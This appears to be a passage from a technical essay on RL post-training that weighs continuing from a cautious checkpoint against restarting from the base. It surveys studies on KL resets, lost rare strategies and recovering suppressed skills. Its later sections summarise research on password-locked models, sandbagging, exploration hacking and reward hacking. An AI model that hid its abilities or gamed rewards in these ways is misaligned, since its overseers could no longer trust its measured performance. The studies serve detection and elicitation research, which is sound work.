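An earlier team had introduced resets to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward late in training. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets had any other benefit by comparing them with a weaker penalty, which in theory leads to the same optimal policy. On the 1B Pythia model, no fixed penalty strength matched the resets. Weakening the penalty in stages, so that each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding reset, worked better than a fixed penalty but still did worse than the resets.

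Their explanation is that resets keep the policy where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. With further training, the policy drifts towards a "flat" region, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. The reward model agreed better with the judge in these regions, whereas a sharp peak in the reward often comes from a quirk of the reward model, such as scoring certain formatting too highly. The next reset makes the flat region the reference, and a fairly strong penalty holds the policy near it, which a weak penalty tied to the original model does not do. The policy therefore needs time to reach a flat region before each reset. Longer gaps between resets gave better results, but gaps of 400 steps took too much compute to be practical.

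The advantage was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm, the public collection of instructions and answers that Wolf and colleagues used. With Qwen models, resets did better than an ordinary KL penalty at 0.5 billion parameters (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). Ackermann and colleagues ran the pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Resets did worse in two runs, by 2.8 and 0.5 points, and better by 3.9 points in the run with the most accurate reward model. Penalising steep gradients directly, without a KL penalty, gave the best result at all three sizes. Resets also did little for DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no reward model whose sharp peaks the policy could exploit.

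Resets therefore seem most worthwhile when the reward model is fairly accurate and the developer can train well past the point where the reward levels off. This may also explain why continuing succeeded here and failed for Wolf and colleagues. Their reward models were a fraction of the policy's size and learned from 1,000 new comparisons per round, while Ackermann and colleagues built each reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy. For resets with the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.2 to 0.4, which are thousands of times higher than 0.0001, although the rewards may not be on the same scale. A conservative checkpoint that has stayed close to a trusted reference under a strong penalty is more like these policies than the ones that failed to recover.

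Ackermann and colleagues used the same reward throughout, so they did not encounter the main drawback of moving the reference, which is that it carries the old reward's mistakes forward. For the coding agent, every reset of the reference during the cautious training would have made the compact routine rarer.

### How rare strategies disappear during training

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of resets that bears more directly on suppressed strategies. It measures a policy's coverage by the average number of answers the policy must write to produce one of the best. For a single prompt, this is 1 divided by the probability of a best answer, so a lower number means better coverage.

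In a constructed example with one prompt, the base model needs at most six attempts to produce the best answer. Standard policy-gradient training increases the expected reward at every step, but at first it makes the best answer extremely rare. The reward then levels off, and training takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve is too weak to protect the best answer. Restarting from the pretrained base is therefore not automatically safe either, since the policy can almost stop producing the best answer early in training.

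Resets allow a strong penalty in each round because small improvements add up over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the policy after every round produces best answers at least half as often as the base model did. The guarantee covers only answers that are best under the reward in use, so it did not protect the compact routine, which was not among the best answers under the cautious reward.

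Their formulas also give a rough idea of how much more sampling and training the coding agent's developer would need under the new reward if it started from the conservative checkpoint. If the compact routine is the best answer, the pretrained base needs 100 attempts on average to produce it and the conservative checkpoint about 14,700. The number of resets in the guarantee depends on the logarithm of this average, so it only about doubles. The limits on total samples and training steps are proportional to the average, so they are about 147 times as high. These are upper limits for a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features, and a real run might need much less. They do suggest that resets alone would not make up for the near loss of a strategy.

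### A larger model that keeps training

No one seems to have published a replication of the four-round comparison with a larger model. The nearest evidence is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 human choices simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

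The "periodic" method of Asghari and colleagues reset the policy and the reward model to their initial weights after every 25,600 choices and retrained both on all the data so far. The policy's initial weights were an SFT checkpoint, as in the smaller experiment. Their "online" method continued training both models from their current weights, with updates after every 64 choices. Both methods did much better than collecting all the choices on the SFT checkpoint's answers and training once. Asghari and colleagues note that the periodic method improves as the rounds get shorter, but that training new models each time becomes too expensive, so their main method continues from the current weights. That expense matters less to a developer who needs only one restart.

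Continuing was not stable at first. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tanked", as Asghari and colleagues put it. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse avoided the worst of it, as did a lower learning rate, but both gave a weaker policy than the remedy they settled on, which was a small change to the training signal. For each answer, the signal was originally

p − ½

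where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats another answer to the same prompt. They trained on every pair in both orders, so the two signals always added up to zero, and the push away from one answer was exactly as strong as the push towards the other. Adding a small positive number to every signal tips the balance towards reinforcing what the policy writes. With this change, the online policy kept improving. Their full method also asked for choices between the answers about which the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what training once achieved with 200,000.

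The online policy's KL penalty used a running average of the policy's own past weights as the reference, so the reference followed the policy much as it does with resets. The experiment by Asghari and colleagues is therefore a second case in which a continued policy did well with a moving reference and a reward model at least as large as the policy. It does not show how much the starting weights mattered, because the online method also updated far more often, selected its training pairs differently and used the modified signal. It does show that continued policies do not always collapse as they did in the smaller experiment.

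None of these experiments started from a conservative checkpoint. A direct test could reuse Wolf and colleagues' setup, but with a first-round judge that rejects a whole class of correct answers because it cannot check them. The second-round judge would accept those answers. Policies could start the second round from the conservative checkpoint, the SFT checkpoint or a mixture of the two, and the researchers would record how much training each needed to reach the same gold score and how often each used the newly permitted answers. The four original rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring, so running eight seeds from each of the three starting points would take less than 1,300 GPU-hours. A policy as small as theirs is unlikely to find strategies that a 7-billion-parameter judge cannot follow, so the researchers would have to build in the first judge's blind spot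 by hand.

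## How earlier fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning

A conservative checkpoint has usually been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, and either can make a model harder to train further. The four-round comparison by Wolf and colleagues did not settle the effect of SFT, but other experiments have varied the training a language model receives before reinforcement learning.

### Too much supervised fine-tuning

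In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They saved one checkpoint after 2 epochs and another after 32. The learning rate stayed constant, so the checkpoints differed only in how long they had trained. They then trained both checkpoints with the same reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. The overall score in the table gives equal weight to five mathematics benchmarks and three on other subjects.

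| Measure | 2 epochs of SFT | 32 epochs of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt, before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra MATH-500 problems solved with several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Overall score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Overall score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 |

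Before reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch checkpoint scored higher than the 2-epoch checkpoint, but a developer who chose it for that reason would have ended up with the weaker model. There were two warning signs: its entropy was far lower, and with several attempts per problem it solved 27.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the 2-epoch checkpoint solved 30.5%.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the weights and found that the long SFT had moved a small share of them very far from their base-model values. Reinforcement learning then changed the weights much less than SFT had, so it was unlikely to reverse those shifts. The 32-epoch model also had larger gradients throughout reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less and its reward rose less. They take this as a sign that the model had reached a sharp region of the loss, where training is difficult.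 Large gradients that keep changing direction would have this effect because their steps partly cancel out.

Low entropy is a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step produces nearly the same answer every time, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

### Averaging with the base and resetting neurons

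The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose changes the weights before reinforcement learning starts. They call it Rejuvenation. It begins by mixing the over-trained model with the pretrained base:

θ_fuse = α θ_SFT + (1 − α) θ_base

This step halves every change that SFT made to the weights when α is 0.5, the default. It resembles shrink-and-perturb and the interpolation that Wolf and colleagues used between rounds, but it pulls the weights towards the pretrained base.

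The remaining steps deal with the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfidence:

1. Run the base and the over-trained model on the same example answers, and find the tokens where their entropies differ most.
2. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every neuron in the over-trained model raised the token's score.
3. Take the top 1% of neurons for each token, and set their weights in the averaged model back to the base's values.

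A transformer's score for a token is approximately a sum of contributions from its layers, and each layer's contribution can be divided among its neurons. The estimate in step 2 uses this sum. For neurons that affect the sum only indirectly, Liu and colleagues multiply the neuron's activity by the gradient of the score. They use the results to rank neurons and do not claim a full causal explanation.

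Rejuvenation initially lowered the over-trained model's overall score from 10.0 to 5.4. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 17.5, compared with 14.9 without rejuvenation and 17.0 for the 2-epoch model. Averaging alone brought it to 17.0, so resetting neurons added only half a point. Even that gain is uncertain, because resetting 0.5% of neurons per token gave 16.7 and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both worse than averaging alone.

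In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle simulated customer-service requests. They write that the remedy brought the over-trained model up to or beyond the moderately trained one on both tasks. On the retail task, however, the over-trained model scored 77.0% with the remedy, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained model. On the airline task, the over-trained model did best without the remedy, at 19.9%.

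Few developers would run SFT for 32 epochs, and ordinary SFT seems to do much less damage. When Liu and colleagues applied the averaging step to the 2-epoch checkpoint, its final overall score rose from 17.0 to 17.6, although mathematics fell by 1.1 points while other subjects rose by 2.2. A conservative checkpoint would be at greater risk if its developer had trained it for many epochs on a small set of carefully approved answers. The developer could then try the averaging step if it still had the base's weights.

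### Reinforcement learning and the set of solvable problems

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose for every model on all four test sets. With hundreds of attempts per problem, however, the trained models did worse than their starting models in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the run Nguyen and colleagues analysed in most detail, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell below its starting value after about 300 steps and kept falling.

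The biggest drop, from 48.2% to 25.3%, was on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Every answer on that exam is a whole number below 1,000, so the starting model may have guessed some of them correctly. Guessing is less likely to explain the losses on the other two test sets, whose answers take more varied forms.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the losses to the way an update on one problem affects the others. Suppose the model trains on answer y to problem x. For a small learning rate η, the change in the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

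Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η K A

A is the advantage of answer y, which is positive if y did better than average. K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). If the gradients point in similar directions, K is positive and the probabilities of the two answers rise or fall together. If they point in opposing directions, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely.

To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues collected answers from the starting model and tracked their probabilities during training. Updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers to problems outside the current batch, which they call negative interference. Pass@128 fell more between checkpoints with more interference.

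Under softmax, common answers have a head start over rare ones even on a single problem, and interference adds to it. For example, suppose a policy gives 80% probability to one correct answer, 5% to another correct answer and 15% to a wrong one. If correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.85. The slopes for the three raw scores are 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 and 0.15 × (−0.85) = −0.1275. After one step of size 1, the common correct answer rises to 83.2% and the wrong one falls to 12.2%. The rare correct answer also falls, to 4.6%, even though it earns full reward.

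The coding agent could therefore lose the compact routine even if nobody penalised it. If the old reviewers had rewarded any code that passed the tests, the plain routine would still have replaced the compact one.

Something like this happened to the Qwen models, which could solve mathematics problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at first, and the models gradually stopped using code during training. One of the test sets contained problems on which code had been more accurate, and the models got worse at those.

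### Why a KL penalty does not prevent the loss

A KL penalty only weakly discourages a policy from dropping a rare correct answer. In theory the answer should survive, because at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, two answers with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. But real runs stop short of the optimum, and the penalty for dropping a rare answer is small. Each answer y contributes π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to the divergence, which goes to zero as π(y) does. Reducing the compact routine from 1% to 0.007% adds only about 0.01 to the divergence, a penalty of 0.0005 in reward if β is 0.05.

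A checkpoint with a small KL divergence from its reference may have lost rare strategies even if its general abilities are intact. Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between KL divergence and forgetting, but it concerned older abilities in general, so it does not rule this out.

Nguyen and colleagues propose training only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so that easy problems don't dominate training. They also reverse the direction of the KL penalty, so that the policy loses reward when it stops giving probability to answers the starting model would have written. When given many attempts, models trained this way did better than ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons and better than the starting models in 9. Their single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's in 7 of the 12.

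A developer that expects its oversight to improve could use a method like this during cautious training, but it would partly work against the purpose of that training. The reversed penalty preserves whatever the starting model did, including strategies that the overseers could not judge and therefore wanted the model to avoid.

### Keeping a long run going

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that a run that appears to have stalled can sometimes continue from the same weights. The NVIDIA team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned through SFT to reason step by step. They trained it on 136,000 mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction-following tasks in eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

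Towards the end of the first run, scores became unstable. When the team extended that run with the same settings, its score on a set of competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They then tried a "hard reset", which combined a reference reset like those of Ackermann and colleagues with a fresh optimiser state. Scores began to rise again with the rest of the setup unchanged. The team reset again in later runs, often with other changes, such as more attempts per prompt or a penalty for answers that failed to end properly.

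They reset the reference model to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward. But the penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.0001, and they always reset the optimiser at the same time, so the optimiser's old statistics may have been the real problem. This matters for the coding agent because a KL penalty with the conservative checkpoint as its reference discourages the agent from moving away from the old caution. If the agent's continued run stalled, the developer could first reset the optimiser alone.

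*Scaling Up RL* also describes several ways to keep entropy up. The team sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and skipped prompts where every answer succeeded or every answer failed. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token within an update once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. The team also raised this limit to 40%, so a token at 1% could reach 1.4% instead of 1.2% before the limit applied.

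By the end, average scores had risen by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the starting model had often put its answers in the wrong tags. The model made no meaningful progress on some of the harder puzzle types, which the team attributes to missing skills or knowledge. The team suggests that more fine-tuning data might be needed before reinforcement learning.

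### Higher scores and fewer solvable problems

*Scaling Up RL* reports only average scores and single-attempt accuracy, so the NVIDIA result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the set of solvable problems shrinks. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, single-attempt accuracy also kept improving while pass@256 fell. The NVIDIA model could have lost rare solutions without any change in the published scores that would reveal it.

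It may also have kept them. The NVIDIA team trained on a wider range of tasks and took more care to preserve entropy. Nguyen and colleagues cite related work in which some of the same NVIDIA researchers attribute shrinkage to reinforcement learning that was too short and starting models that were too specialised. Settling the question would require tracking pass@k at large k throughout a run as long as NVIDIA's.

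If the coding agent's average reward has levelled off, a reset or different training settings might be enough. But a reset will not bring back the compact routine if the agent has almost stopped writing it, and the average reward may look normal even then.

### Reinforcement learning straight from pretraining

A developer who restarts from the pretrained base could skip SFT. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model they pretrained on 50 billion tokens. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and trained each one in three ways: reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. Each run continued until it stopped improving.

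Reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18% when applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had not been given any worked solutions during fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the other route, SFT raised pass@32 a great deal, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but does not start solving new ones. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happens because SFT has already provided solutions to the same questions, so the model has little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

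This is weaker evidence for skipping SFT than it might appear, because both routes ended at about the same pass@32, and SFT had produced most of the gain before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning alone had a clearer advantage outside mathematics, where it left scores on six benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

The benefits also depended on the task and the data. With checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the scores above exclude those runs. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion mathematics-heavy tokens to pretraining closed that gap, but increasing the model to 4 billion parameters did not make reinforcement learning more effective. When SFT used an average of 23 correct solutions per problem instead of one, it beat reinforcement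 learning on pass@32.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 for this small model but usually lowered pass@k at large k for the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained. The models' starting abilities probably account for some of the difference. A model that gets 2% of its answers right has a lot of room to improve at any k. The largest model that Nguyen and colleagues trained could solve 96% of one test set within a few hundred attempts before reinforcement learning, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, too few to reveal the loss of solutions that appear once in several hundred.

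They also tried a combined method, which applied the average of an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at each step. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, it gave the highest pass@32 for every checkpoint but a lower pass@1 than the others. A developer who restarts could use it to keep showing the model examples of a rare strategy, such as the compact routine, while also rewarding the model's own attempts.

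### When skipping supervised fine-tuning fails

In other experiments, reinforcement learning from the base failed. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used a card game in which the player combines four numbers into a formula that equals 24 and writes the cards, numbers and formula in a fixed format. They found that reinforcement learning "can hardly converge without SFT". The base model followed the instructions so poorly that almost all its answers received low scores, which made the updates unstable.

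Jin and colleagues also saw reward hacking in runs that started from the base model or from a very early SFT checkpoint. The reward rose while the share of games solved stayed low or did not change. They note that this differs from what DeepSeek reported for reinforcement learning without SFT.

After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 1 and 5 points higher on three mathematics competitions. But its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. A developer who retrains from the base to remove excessive caution could therefore lose behaviour it wants to keep, and should test for this throughout the new training.

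Differences in the starting models' chances of earning a reward help reconcile the two sets of results. Bansal and colleagues pretrained their model on a mix that was 20% mathematics, then tested it on school mathematics and also rewarded correct formatting. The card game required an unfamiliar format. In one SFT run by Jin and colleagues, 80% of the model's steps on test games still had an illegal format at checkpoint 10, and almost none did by checkpoint 50. A short round of SFT may therefore be enough for a base model to begin earning rewards.

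In the same game, too much SFT made models worse at playing under a changed rule. Jin and colleagues trained models with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested them with the cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as accuracy under the original rule improved. They then ran reinforcement learning from a range of SFT checkpoints of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but only from checkpoints that solved about 40% to 80% of games under the original rule. Below that range almost all attempts fail and above it almost all succeed, so the algorithm has few contrasts to learn from.

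With a Qwen model and GRPO, reinforcement learning helped from most checkpoints with accuracies of about 32% to 57% and hurt from every later one. The exact range may not generalize beyond this setup, and the test had only 234 games, so a change of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. But the other results also fit the idea that reinforcement learning works better from intermediate checkpoints. The over-trained mathematics model had become too uniform in its answers, and the earliest pretraining checkpoints sometimes received too little reward to start improving.

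The coding agent's success rate under the new reward is the one that matters. The conservative checkpoint may pass every test on sorting tasks, which would put it above the useful range if only passing counted. But if the new reward also measures speed, the same answers could all score low. The developer should therefore rescore a sample of answers with the new review tools before judging whether a starting point is suitable.

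### Measurements before choosing

Entropy, pass@k at large k, and a short trial run can help the developer choose a starting point without training a full model from each candidate. The developer should run all three on the conservative checkpoint, the SFT checkpoint and the base, using the same prompts. A base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt, as Bansal and colleagues provided, or the results will mostly reflect its difficulty following the format.

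Entropy is the easiest to measure. If the conservative checkpoint's entropy is several times lower than the SFT checkpoint's, as it was for the over-trained mathematics model, continuing from it may be difficult. There is no agreed threshold, and higher entropy is not always better. The NVIDIA team found one setting that raised entropy without improving learning.

Average entropy also won't reveal the loss of a single strategy. Reducing the compact routine's probability from 1% to 0.007% lowers the entropy of the choice between the two routines by about 0.055. If the agent makes that choice once in a 300-token answer, the average entropy per token falls by less than 0.0002.

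Pass@k is better at detecting such a loss, provided k is large. To estimate it, the developer samples n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c answers that succeed. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen answers include no success. If 10 of 1,000 answers use a sound compact routine, the estimate for k = 64 is 49%. The developer would need to count only sound compact routines as successes, since a test that also accepts the plain routine would not reveal the loss. If only 0.007% of answers used a sound compact routine, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

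A plot of ordinary pass@k over a range of k is also useful. If the conservative checkpoint scores higher than the base at k = 1 but lower at k = 256, its earlier training has probably made it more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. They compared successive pretraining checkpoints, so the pattern may not hold between a conservative checkpoint and its base.

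Before changing any weights, the developer can also divide the same sampled answers into groups, score them with the new reward, and count the groups in which the scores differ, since GRPO gets no training signal from groups with identical scores. Even if the count is high, the differences may not concern the right strategy, so the developer should also check how many groups contain a compact routine.

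Trial runs test learning directly but take more compute. Running two random seeds from each of three starting points for a tenth of the planned length would take 60% as much compute as one full run. Liu and colleagues warn that such comparisons take a lot of compute and are sensitive to training settings and noise. A learning rate that suits the SFT checkpoint may be wrong for the conservative one, so testing only one rate could lead developers to reject a usable starting point.

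The scores at the end of a short trial can also mislead. The mathematics model that Liu and colleagues treated with Rejuvenation began reinforcement learning about 5 points behind the untreated one and finished 2.6 points ahead. In an early NVIDIA experiment, sampling at a high temperature gave lower rewards at first and higher ones later. The developer should therefore compare how fast each run is improving as well as its latest score, measure pass@k at large k before and after the trial, and count how often each run produces a sound compact routine. If the run from the conservative checkpoint never produces one, while the run from the SFT checkpoint produces them increasingly often, a higher average reward is not a good reason to continue from the conservative checkpoint.

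## Experiments on recovering suppressed capabilities

If the conservative checkpoint writes no compact routine in 1,000 attempts, the developer still does not know whether the agent has lost the ability or has just stopped using it. The answer affects which starting point is better:

- A hidden capability is still present in the weights, but the agent rarely or never uses it. A little training may bring it back, which favours continuing.
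- A damaged capability is one that the base has and that later training has partly erased. The agent would have to relearn it, which favours restarting.
- If the model never learned the capability, the base lacks it too, and going back recovers nothing.

Experiments on suppressed capabilities provide the strongest evidence for continuing from the conservative checkpoint. In most of them, a small amount of training restored nearly all of the missing performance.

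### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid capabilities in models and measured how fully further training restored them. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming and mathematics tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then trained these models further without the password.

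SFT on correct answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. The exception was explaining the mistake in a piece of code. Performance on that task stayed well below the level the model reached with the password, probably because reinforcement learning had taught the strong version to write better explanations than the ones in the examples.

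Examples from one subject usually restored performance on the others too, even when each subject had its own password. A few good parallel sorting routines might therefore restore the coding agent's ability to write parallel code for other tasks. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked model outperformed it but often fell far short of its own hidden ability.

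### Training with rewards alone

The developer of the coding agent has new review tools but may have few good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this situation by letting the locked models write their own answers and rewarding the correct ones. In one method, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the locked behaviour produced some correct answers. It worked much less well on competition mathematics, where the imitated model was very weak and the locked model seldom found a good solution. When the locked behaviour was to output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. A round of SFT on examples of middling quality often helped reinforcement learning reach high performance in fewer steps.

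For the coding agent, only compact routines would count as successes. If the rates in the earlier sampling example stayed the same during training, the base would produce about 320 compact routines in 50 rounds of 640 attempts, and the conservative checkpoint would produce about two.

### Later tests of hidden skills

More recent studies have used similar models to test ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Changing a small part of each model's internal activity recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between its locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

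Recovering a skill by changing a model's activations is better evidence that the skill was hidden than recovering it through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning restores a behaviour, it can be unclear whether the training revealed the skill or taught it again. Changing activations leaves the weights as they were, so it is unlikely to teach the model anything. The method also worked on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, which is how the coding agent acquired most of its caution.

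Reinforcement learning restores suppressed skills less reliably than SFT. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning could fail to restore a strongly suppressed skill that SFT on example answers quickly recovered. If a reinforcement learning run stalls, the conservative checkpoint may still have the compact routine, so the developer should try SFT on some examples before going back to the pretrained base.

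### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small transformers to find out why hidden skills come back so easily. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely removes a capability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it.

In one experiment, a model was pretrained to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. It was then fine-tuned to count b on strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a, so it could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. If the model had seen few examples of counting b in pretraining, it learned this shortcut and no longer appeared able to count a. But the old ability was still there. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored it.

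Retraining also suggested that the fine-tuned models had kept some of their ability to count a. A fine-tuned model that had taken the shortcut regained perfect accuracy at counting a after about 3,000 training steps, and models whose pretraining had included more counting of b needed between 100 and 1,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

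Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that wrote short children's stories. They trained several models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again. They also trained a comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist. It includes only the two suppressed models that began retraining level with the comparison model, because some of the others still wrote twists in up to 69% of their stories.

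| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models learned faster, but the comparison model caught up by 3,000 steps. A model can learn even a skill missing from its pretraining if it has examples to imitate. The percentages are rough. Almost all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of stories.

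The wrapper account is most convincing for light fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the higher rates sometimes changed the model's internal computation more deeply. Their results may not apply to agents like Cursor's, whose post-training used more compute than pretraining.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data. In their theorem, if the pretraining set is k times as large as the fine-tuning set, training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning set about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends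 this account from whole datasets to individual training examples.

The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main weakness of their theory.

To test the idea, they saved models at three points during SFT, then trained later models on answers from earlier ones and earlier models on answers from later ones. Training later models on earlier models' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The losses come from different sets of answers, so part of the gap may exist only because the earlier models' answers were more predictable.

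Their other experiment is closer to the coding agent's situation. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the original training performed better at first but lost that behaviour faster before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

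This suggests that the coding agent's caution may be easier to remove than it was to teach. But a model that fully returned to its pretraining behaviour would write the compact routine only 1% of the time. That is often enough for reinforcement learning to reward, but the new training would still have to make the routine more common. The tendency to revert to pretraining behaviour also affects everything else the agent learned in fine-tuning, so the developer should check that the agent still writes code that compiles and passes its tests.

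### Hidden and damaged knowledge

Further training can also make a model forget things that nobody meant to suppress. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the model often still has the knowledge in such cases but approaches the task differently. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that this kind of forgetting and actual loss of knowledge can happen in the same training run.

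One study pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled only those in B. Recall of the facts in A quickly collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new people continued, even though the facts in A never appeared again. After that, recall declined slowly and did not recover.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory that represents the subject of each fact i by a vector

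k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the facts have in common. Because every fact contains some of μ, learning a new one also moves the model's internal representations of the old ones. To a first approximation, each old representation h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −α δ

where δ is the average error gradient on the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so they all move together and keep their positions relative to one another. The shift favours the kinds of answers found in the new data, which hides the facts in A without erasing them.

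The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each representation to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the part of each representation that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this interferes with them too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts return. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

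Cautious training might affect strategies in a similar way. Penalizing all hard-to-check code at once could mostly hide the compact routine, while a long period of learning particular replacements could slowly erode it. This is only an analogy, because the study concerns facts and supervised training. If it holds, a developer who has saved several conservative checkpoints may do better to continue from an earlier one, where the routine has had less time to erode.

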